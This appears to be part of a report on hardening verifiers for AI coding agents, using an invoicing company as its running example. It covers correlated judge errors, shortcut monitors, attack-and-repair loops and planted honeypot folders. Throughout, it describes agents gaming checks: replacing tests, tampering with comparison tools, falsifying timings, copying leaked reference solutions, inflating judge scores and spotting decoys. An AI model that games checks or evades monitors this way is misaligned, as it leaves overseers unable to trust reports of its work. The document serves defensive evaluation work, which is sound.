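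The invoicing company has the same problem with its old program. If a code reader uses that program as its reference, it will approve the three old tax errors that the tests also approve. The reader should work from the written billing rules instead, without seeing the test results or the workers' explanations of their code.

An evaluator can also lose its independence during the evaluation. The Qwen Team had an agent assess whole software projects and found that it sometimes repaired the code before judging it, ran the project's own tests instead of writing new ones, or made excuses for failures. The company can give the evaluator a read-only copy of the code to prevent repairs, and can remove the workers' tests before the evaluation starts.

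### Errors that programmers and models share

People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately from one specification. On a million test inputs, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem without copying one another.

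Researchers met a similar limit when they combined reward models, which predict human preferences and supply the score in training. In 2023, Coste and colleagues reported that taking the lowest score from several reward models, or penalising disagreement among them, made the score harder to exploit. Later that year, Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining models reduced gaming but did not eliminate it, because all the models in a group could make the same error. Groups did better when their members differed from the earliest stage of training than when they differed only in the last.

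Language models from different developers also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company. A model that judges others by its own answers marks shared mistakes as correct, so it tends to overrate weaker models.

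*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found the same trend towards similar mistakes across 130 models. The researchers also had nine models judge written answers without an answer key. The judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). The invoicing company should at least not use the workers' own model, or a closely related one, to read their code.

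A panel of judges can be worth surprisingly few independent ones. The standard estimate for *k* judges with average correlation ρ is

```
effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)
```

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges without limit would raise the figure only to 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time; if their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. Keeping only the best judge from each family left the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

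These sentences were often ambiguous, and the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But the correlation was slightly higher when the task was to choose the better of two responses, where the answers were clear. Kohli notes that the results might differ for code review. Panels of ten humans did better, with an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 effective judges.

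Newer models may be more likely to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of paired responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. The errors of ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of about 0.2. The researchers could not explain why the strong models shared so many errors. Item difficulty, as measured by the small models, did not account for it.

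This does not mean that the company should choose weak judges. On the averages that Hossain and colleagues report, the joint-error formula gives these rates for pairs of judges:

| Pair | Both wrong | They disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Two strong models | 5.5% | 11% |
| A strong model and a small one | 4.8% | 35% |
| Two small models | 16% | 36% |

A small model's errors had almost no correlation with a strong model's (0.07), so pairing a strong model with a small one catches slightly more mistakes than pairing it with a second strong model. But it also more than triples the number of disagreements that somebody has to settle. That person's time would probably be better used on a check that relies on different evidence, such as the process log.

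Giving a single judge more evidence can also help more than adding votes. The Qwen Team had a model decide whether a coding task's tests matched its written request, and scored it on a measure that combines missed problems and false alarms. Increasing the number of votes from three to five raised the score from 75.0 to 78.4. Keeping three votes but adding worked examples and the original repair instead raised it to 81.2. The differences are small, and the experiment concerned task quality rather than gaming, but the results are consistent with those from the judge panels.

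### A model judge behind passing tests

Some developers now run a model-based check on work that has already passed its tests. *The Verification Horizon* explains the appeal by comparing verifiers on three qualities, of which most have only two: low running cost at scale, good coverage of the user's intention, and resistance to gaming.

| Verifier | Strengths | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Executable tests | Cheap, fairly hard to game | Cover a thin layer of the intention |
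| Model judges | Cheap, cover more of it | A stronger model can exploit them |
| Human experts | Cover it well, hard to game | Too slow and costly at scale |

Tests and a model judge have different weaknesses, which is a reason to expect them to be wrong about the same case less often than two sets of tests or two judges would be.

The Qwen Team put this into practice with a monitor that checks the full record of a run, including commands, network connections, opened files and edits, for patterns such as a search for the original repair. During training, a run that matched a pattern received a lower reward even if it passed the tests. Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, the model trained without the monitor passed the tests with a flagged shortcut in 28.57% of runs and without a flag in 40.22%. For the model trained with the monitor, the shares were 0.56% and 60.53%.

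The same monitor served for both training and measurement, so the 0.56% includes only shortcuts that the monitor could recognise, and some of the 20-point gain in clean passes may be shortcuts it missed. The overall pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%. Finding out how many of the remaining passes were free of shortcuts would require checking a sample with a method not used in training.

### How feedback makes checks fail together

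A replanning pipeline can get a bad program past two checks by trying repeatedly. Suppose that two independent checks each pass 10% of bad programs, so that 1% pass both, and that the pipeline submits 20 bad programs with different faults. The chance that at least one passes both checks is 18%. If the two checks' results on bad programs have a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 68%. If the checks are independent but the second runs only once, on the first program to pass the first check, and a failure ends the job, the chance is about 9%.

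This arithmetic leaves out the orchestrator's learning, which makes the problem worse. As with spot checks, an orchestrator that is told why the code reader rejected its program may switch to a shortcut that the reader does not recognise. After several rounds, the remaining bad programs are those that both checks miss, so the correlation the company measured on ordinary work will be too low for the programs it has to judge.

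Training has the same effect, with many more attempts. When the Qwen Team trained models using a judge that scored web pages from their code and fixed screenshots, the models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. A judge that operated the pages in a browser did not reward this. For the coding monitor, the team had a reviewer model inspect new runs after each stage of training and add any new shortcuts to the list. The team concluded that no fixed check stays effective as the model improves, so developers have to keep rebuilding their checks.

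Even *CUA-GYM*'s barrier lets some feedback through. The Generator never reads the scoring program, but after a failed round it reads the Discriminator's review, which includes the scores and a recommendation. If a task is ambiguous, the two agents could gradually settle on the same misreading and still satisfy every condition. The later panel and trial run are useful partly because neither is involved in that exchange.

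The code reader's comments and the process log should therefore go to a person, as the held-out test failures do. If that person relays a check's reason for rejecting a program, the company should stop treating that check as independent for the rest of the job.

### Ways to combine the verdicts

The company can require every check to pass, take a majority vote, or let one check decide and use the others to trigger human review. The table compares these rules for three checks that each pass 10% of bad programs and reject 5% of good ones. It assumes the human reviewer always judges correctly.

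| Rule | Bad passed, independent errors | Bad passed, half of each check's misses common to all | Good rejected, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three must pass | 0.1% | 5.0% | 14% |
| Two of three must pass | 2.8% | 5.8% | 0.7% |
| One decides, the others raise an alarm | 0.1% | 5.0% | 5% |

Majority voting rejects good work least often, and suits checks that are about equally reliable and use the same evidence. When the judges are language models, however, it often does no better than the best single judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best model on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one of the models was right. Picking the best model requires some known answers. More sophisticated ways of counting votes have not helped much. The stable methods that Kohli tried closed at most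 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, and no rule that Hossain and colleagues tested was consistently better than a plain majority.

A majority vote has a more basic flaw as a way to detect gaming. Suppose a worker copies expected totals from the billing database and hides them well. The tests pass and the code reader finds nothing, but the process log shows the connection to the database. A vote would accept the program two to one, discarding the only evidence of the copying.

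Requiring all three to pass keeps that evidence but turns every false alarm into a rejection. Letting the tests decide, with the reader and the log as alarms, catches the same bad programs, but someone must spend time investigating the alarms. In the table's example, alarms go off for about 9% of good programs and 10% of bad ones, or roughly one in ten submissions. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour for panels that check facts without sources. When the judges are likely to share an error, the system sends any claim they accept to be checked against evidence.

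An alarm helps only if someone responds to it, and people can easily fail to, as when OpenAI missed warnings before the Hugging Face incident. The company should hold the program until the person responding to the alarm has finished, so that ignoring it delays acceptance. If there is proof that a worker opened the expected invoices, the company should reject the submission outright.

The company can also measure how independent its checks are by running them on programs it knows to be bad. For example, an engineer could put a different fault into each of 100 copies of a working program. If the tests pass 10 copies, the code reader passes 10, and 6 copies pass both, the correlation is about 0.56. With so few cases, the true rate at which both checks pass a bad program could be anywhere from about 2% to 13%, but that range still excludes the 1% expected if the checks were independent.

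Counting how often the checks disagree on ordinary submissions does not establish that they fail independently. Hossain and colleagues altered a dataset so that one group of judges failed together on up to a fifth of the items. The correlation between all the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent, but its majority decisions became less reliable.

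## Attacking the check before relying on it

An engineer who plants faults in 100 copies of a program tests the checks only against faults they can think of. A pipeline searching for a way to pass may find others. The company can look for these in advance by assigning an agent to get a passing verdict without doing the task.

### The procedure

1. Copy the verifier, the request and the workers' environment to a sealed machine that holds no customer data.
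2. Tell an attacking agent to pass the check without doing the task, and let it read the verifier's code.
3. If it passes, confirm that its work is wrong.
4. Repair the weakness it used.
5. Run the repaired verifier on the attack, which must now fail, and on every known good solution, which must still pass.
6. Give the original request to a fresh agent that has seen neither the verifier nor any earlier solution. Its honest work must pass too.
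7. Keep the repair only if it survives steps 5 and 6, then attack again.

The machine has to be sealed because an agent told to defeat a check may attack whatever else it can reach. Step 3 matters because an attacker sometimes completes the task correctly by accident. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a model for wrong repairs to software bugs that would still pass the tests. When the model had not seen the correct repair, 31% of its passing attempts were the correct repair. For a small bug, the correct repair may be the shortest way to pass the tests.

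*Multi-step SWE* describes a shorter version of this procedure, in which the researchers tested each new check against the attack that had prompted it and against the reference solutions.

### Separate grading and a hidden verifier

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) automated the whole procedure and provides the most detailed measurements. The team used 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a set of command-line jobs for agents, and first moved grading to a separate environment. A relatively weak model, GPT-5.6-Luna, then attacked and repaired each verifier for up to 15 rounds. Finally, stronger models that had taken no part in the repairs made three attempts per task under each condition. The table gives the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded.

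| Attempt | Original | Separate grading | After repeated repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with descriptions of known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack with the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest work | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

These figures roughly separate the effects of reach and foresight. Separate grading takes away much of an attacker's reach, while reading the verifier's code gives it almost complete foresight. Separating the grading and hiding the code each reduced attack success far more when the other protection was already in place. Separation cut attack success by 40 points when the attacker could not read the code, but by only 3 points when it could. Hiding the code cut attack success by 29 points on the shared machine and by 66 points after separation.

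The known exploits all relied on reach, interfering with programs that the verifier used, so separation stopped most of them. When the researchers ran the repair rounds without separation, 82.0% of these attacks still succeeded at the end.

The division between reach and foresight isn't exact, because the separate environment at first accepted the agent's whole working folder. An attacker that had read the code could also use it to find harmful files that would get through. Part of the later improvement came from accepting fewer files. When the researchers kept the original list of accepted files, attacks with access to the code still succeeded 86.6% of the time.

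GPT-5.6-Sol ended at 7.8% without hints and 49.3% with the code, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ended at 8.2% without hints and 40.2% with the code. GPT-5.6-Sol also decided whether each passing attack, including its own, was really a cheat.

Zeng and colleagues chose tasks that Luna could both solve and cheat on, so the starting rates do not measure how common weak verifiers are. In a broader audit of 1,860 tasks, attackers without the code got false passes on 22%. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, an earlier paper by an overlapping team (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), reports 16% of 1,968 tasks for what appears to be the same collection of attacks, so the 22% figure is only approximate.

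### One repair or many

Zeng and colleagues also tried collecting up to 15 successful attacks on each separated verifier and repairing everything at once. The next table compares this with repeated repair, again for Claude Opus 5. Validation means reviewing each repair, replaying known good solutions and having a fresh solver make an honest attempt.

| Repair after separation | Attack without hints | Attack with the code | Honest work |
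|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| One repair, validated | 24.5% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| One repair, not validated | 18.6% | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| 2 rounds, validated | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| 5 rounds, validated | 13.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| 15 rounds, validated | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| 15 rounds, not validated | 7.5% | 57.5% | 71.2% |

Two validated rounds of attack and repair, with at most three attacks in each, did better than one validated repair based on many more attacks. Each repair changes the verifier, so the next attack can find weaknesses that nobody would have looked for in the old version. In one bug-fixing task, the attacker first replaced the tests. After the fixer blocked that, the attacker interfered with the tool that compared results, and later it invented answers or ended the test run early. The one-off repair protected the tests but left the comparison tool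 exposed, and Opus got past it in all three attempts with the code, but failed in all three against the repeatedly repaired verifier.

After five rounds, further repairs barely affected attackers who didn't have the code but still hindered those who did. All 15 rounds cost about $1.45 per task in recorded model fees, compared with $0.24 for the one-off repair. The invoicing company can easily afford all 15, and will spend more on paying people to review the repairs than on model fees.

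### Keeping honest solutions valid

A verifier that rejects everything has an attack success rate of zero. Fifteen rounds of repair without validation moved the verifier partway towards rejecting everything. Attacks with access to the code succeeded 5.6 points less often, but honest work passed 20 points less often. Most of the damage had occurred by the second round.

Zhong and colleagues had already seen an extreme case on KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors. To save money, they tested each repair against a single reference solution instead of a fresh solver's work. By the end, no attacks succeeded, but the verifier also rejected every honest program from both test models. The repairs had blocked a standard function that the task's instructions used. The reference solution never called that function, so it kept passing. Relaxing two restrictions raised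 the honest success rate to 98% for one model and 92% for the other, and still no attacks succeeded.

In the October experiment, dropping the replay of known solutions lowered honest success from 91.2% to 87.6%. Dropping only the fresh solver or only the review did not lower it, so the three steps probably catch many of the same mistakes. The fresh solver still found at least one mistake that replay missed. In a task to build an image classifier, a repair left a file off the list of accepted outputs. It passed all 11 replays because none of the known solutions needed that file, but the fresh solver's solution did.

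The invoicing company has only one known good solution, its old program. It should add a few others, such as two or three sales-tax modules by different programmers. To limit the cost, the fresh agent could also rewrite just one module each round.

### Tasks that respond differently to repair

Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment on 53 KernelBench tasks and on 155 from SETA, a collection of automatically generated command-line tasks. These are the results for Claude Opus 5:

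| Tasks | Attempt | Original | Separate grading | After repeated repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Attack without hints | 93.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| KernelBench | Attack with the code | 98.1% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| KernelBench | Honest work | 98.7% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| SETA | Attack without hints | 90.1% | 62.8% | 35.1% |
| SETA | Attack with the code | 98.9% | 95.1% | 74.2% |
| SETA | Honest work | 95.3% | 96.3% | 90.3% |

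On KernelBench, separation included a clock that ran outside the submitted program, and it stopped almost every attacker that could not read the code. Separation helped much less on SETA, where many of the verifiers accepted superficial evidence, such as a made-up report. The repaired verifiers checked more of the work itself, but they also rejected more honest solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest success rate on SETA fell from 92.5% to 84.5%.

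Some tasks have no adequate repair. Zhong and colleagues describe one in which the agent must erase a file so that nobody can recover it. No test inside the container can distinguish this from an ordinary deletion. If the invoicing program has to erase customers' card details, the company will need to inspect the storage system as well as the program's output.

### Repairs that someone has actually run

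Rajan ran one-shot attacks on several current benchmarks. In one attempt the attacker saw only what a worker would see, and in the other it could also read the tests. Wrong solutions passed on 23 of 100 sampled tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2, although its makers had already put 404 hours of engineers' time into repairs. Some of these solutions handled only the tested inputs. On another 35 tasks, a solution passed but the audit could not settle whether it was wrong, so 23% is a minimum for this attacker. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, wrong solutions passed on only 2 of 62 tasks, and in both cases the attacker had read the verifier.

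Each of these 25 tasks now has a repair, either a new test or a corrected verifier. Rajan counted a repair only after running it and finding that the reference solution passed and the wrong solution failed.

An earlier part of the same audit shows why both runs are necessary. A language model wrote tests to block known wrong solutions, and 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result rejected the correct solution. In one version of the experiment, a model judge read the new tests and declared seven of eight tasks repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Rajan also found that in some versions the software had silently given the test writer the wrong attacks to block. The company should therefore make its repair process stop with an error when a file is missing or out of date.

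This is a preprint by a single author, and models made the final judgments about which solutions were wrong. Those judgments can greatly change the result. On the benchmark DeepSWE, Rajan confirmed only 12 wrong solutions among 1,344 that had passed (0.9%). Rajan reports that *TestJack* (2026), an audit that writes new tests for each passing solution, rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE runs. The two audits used different runs, but their definitions of "wrong" probably explain much of the difference. In Rajan's audit, 542 of the 1,344 solutions (40%) behaved differently from the reference on a stated requirement, but the models dismissed most of those differences as harmless or unproven. The invoicing company should therefore use its written billing rules to decide what counts as a wrong invoice before it counts false passes.

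A cheaper test, which needs no attacker, is to damage correct outputs in known ways and see whether the verifier rejects them. Rajan did this for 40 scientific tasks. Five verifiers accepted damaged results, including one that accepted missing values. An attacking agent had tried four of those five tasks and failed on all four, perhaps because it was looking for shortcuts rather than loose tolerances. *Gaia2* (2026) describes a similar test in which researchers alter records of correct actions, some in ways that should still pass and others in ways that should fail. The company could swap two customers' totals, remove a currency symbol or add a cent to the tax, and check that the verifier rejects each altered invoice. It should also make harmless changes, such as adding extra spaces, and check that the verifier accepts them.

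### Planted shortcuts in a running pipeline

To learn how often its pipeline games its checks in ordinary work, the company can plant a harmless shortcut and log each use. This works better than giving the pipeline an impossible task, because the pipeline can still complete the task legitimately.

Roth and colleagues developed this method in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, using text games with planted answers and program faults. Agents generally cheated more as the games got harder. When agents kept their memory across a run of ten games, those that cheated once almost always cheated again. A low rate of using one shortcut was weak evidence of a low rate for another. GPT-5.4, for example, never opened the planted answers but exploited the planted faults in 28% of runs.

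Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, extended the method to 89 command-line tasks. They put the reference solution and the held-out tests in a folder that the agent could open, with a note describing its contents. Software recorded every access to the planted files. The table shows how often agents used the folder's contents, depending on an instruction added to the prompt.

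| Added instruction | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 34.5% | 47.7% |
| Avoid unintended ways of solving the task | 17.4% | 15.9% | 59.8% |
| Avoid exploiting a possible information leak | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
| Do not open solution or test files | 1.1% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| Do not read this folder | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.3% |

The general warning is the most realistic of these, since a company that knew about a leak would close it. The warning roughly halved the rate for two of the models but did not help with Gemini.

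Opening a planted file is not always dishonest. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it. The log also doesn't record gaming that does not involve the planted files, so Roth and colleagues treat the rates as lower bounds.

The invoicing company could plant a folder of false expected invoices in a random fifth of its jobs:

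- The label says that the folder is for grading and that workers must not use it, so that an honest worker does not take the invoices for examples.
- Every total is wrong and matches no real test, so copying it cannot produce a pass.
- Each total is also unusual enough to recognise. If it turns up in the new program, a worker has used the file and not merely opened it.
- The log is outside the agents' control, and the orchestrator never sees it.

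If the log records an access, the company should hold the program while a person reads the run's records. It should also close the real leaks first, because an agent that finds the genuine invoices does not need the false ones. A low access rate may also mean that the agents recognised the trap. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that a security agent identified 97% of decoy systems when told what clues to look for, and 19% otherwise.

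### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose an attacker tries 100 times and never gets a false pass. The true attack success rate could still be above zero. If it is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

```
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

| Clean trials | Upper 95% bound on the rate |
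|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 61 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Some published results look weaker in this light. Across the three collections, Claude Opus 5 at first got false passes on 295 tasks without hints, and after repair 201 of those tasks withstood all three of its attempts. Three attempts without a false pass prove very little about any one task. Rajan's agent failed on all 61 scientific tasks it finished, which puts an upper bound of 4.8% on its success rate on similar tasks. The same formula applies to planted shortcuts. GPT-5.6 Sol used none in 89 runs when told not to open solution or test files, so its true rate under that instruction could be as high as 3.3%.

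A 3% bound is too loose for a pipeline that can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 3% chance of a false pass, 20 attempts have a 46% chance of at least one. Showing that this chance is below 5% would take about 1,170 clean single attempts. The company could instead count an entire 20-round job as one trial and require 59 clean jobs. This takes about as many attempts, but it also tests what the attacker can learn from one round to the next.

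The count has to start again after every repair, because the earlier trials tested a different verifier. Repeating the test until no attack succeeds also weakens the result. If 3% of attacks succeed against a verifier on average, it has about a 5% chance of surviving 100 attacks. If the company tests ten versions this weak, the chance that at least one survives is about 40%. Once the company has a version it wants to keep, it should run a new set of attacks on that version.

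The trials also need to be varied. A hundred attempts by one model with one prompt may all miss the same weakness, and the formula would still give 3%.

### Attackers weaker than the future pipeline

The formula applies only to the attacker the company used. When Rajan attacked the same 49 software tasks with two models, wrong solutions passed on 22.4% of them with Claude Sonnet 4 and on an average of 57.8% with the newer Sonnet 5.5. A company that tested only with the older model would have missed more than half of the weak tasks.

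Giving the attacker the verifier's code partly makes up for lower ability. In the Terminal Bench experiment, after repairs based on Luna's attacks, Opus's attacks without hints succeeded 12.1% of the time when Luna could read the code and 25.8% when it could not. But an attacker that can read the code may still miss things. On one KernelBench task, GPT-5.6-Terra, another of the weaker models, did the attacking and repairing. The loop stopped after five repairs because three more attacks had failed, yet Opus later found another way to falsify the speed measurement.

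Zhong and colleagues argue that the limit matters less when the attacker and the pipeline's model are from the same generation, since they tend to find the same exploits. That is reasonable for the model in use today, but it gives little assurance about next year's model or about exploits that neither model would find. In their Terminal Bench experiment, repairs cut the success rate of model-devised attacks from 39% to 17%, but the rate for attacks based on human ideas fell only from 50% to 39%.

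The invoicing company should therefore attack the check again whenever it plans to give the pipeline a new model, using that model as the attacker and letting it read the verifier's code. Some models may refuse to cheat even when told to, which would also produce a clean record. Before counting any trials, the company should put a known weakness back into a copy of the verifier and confirm that the attacker finds it.
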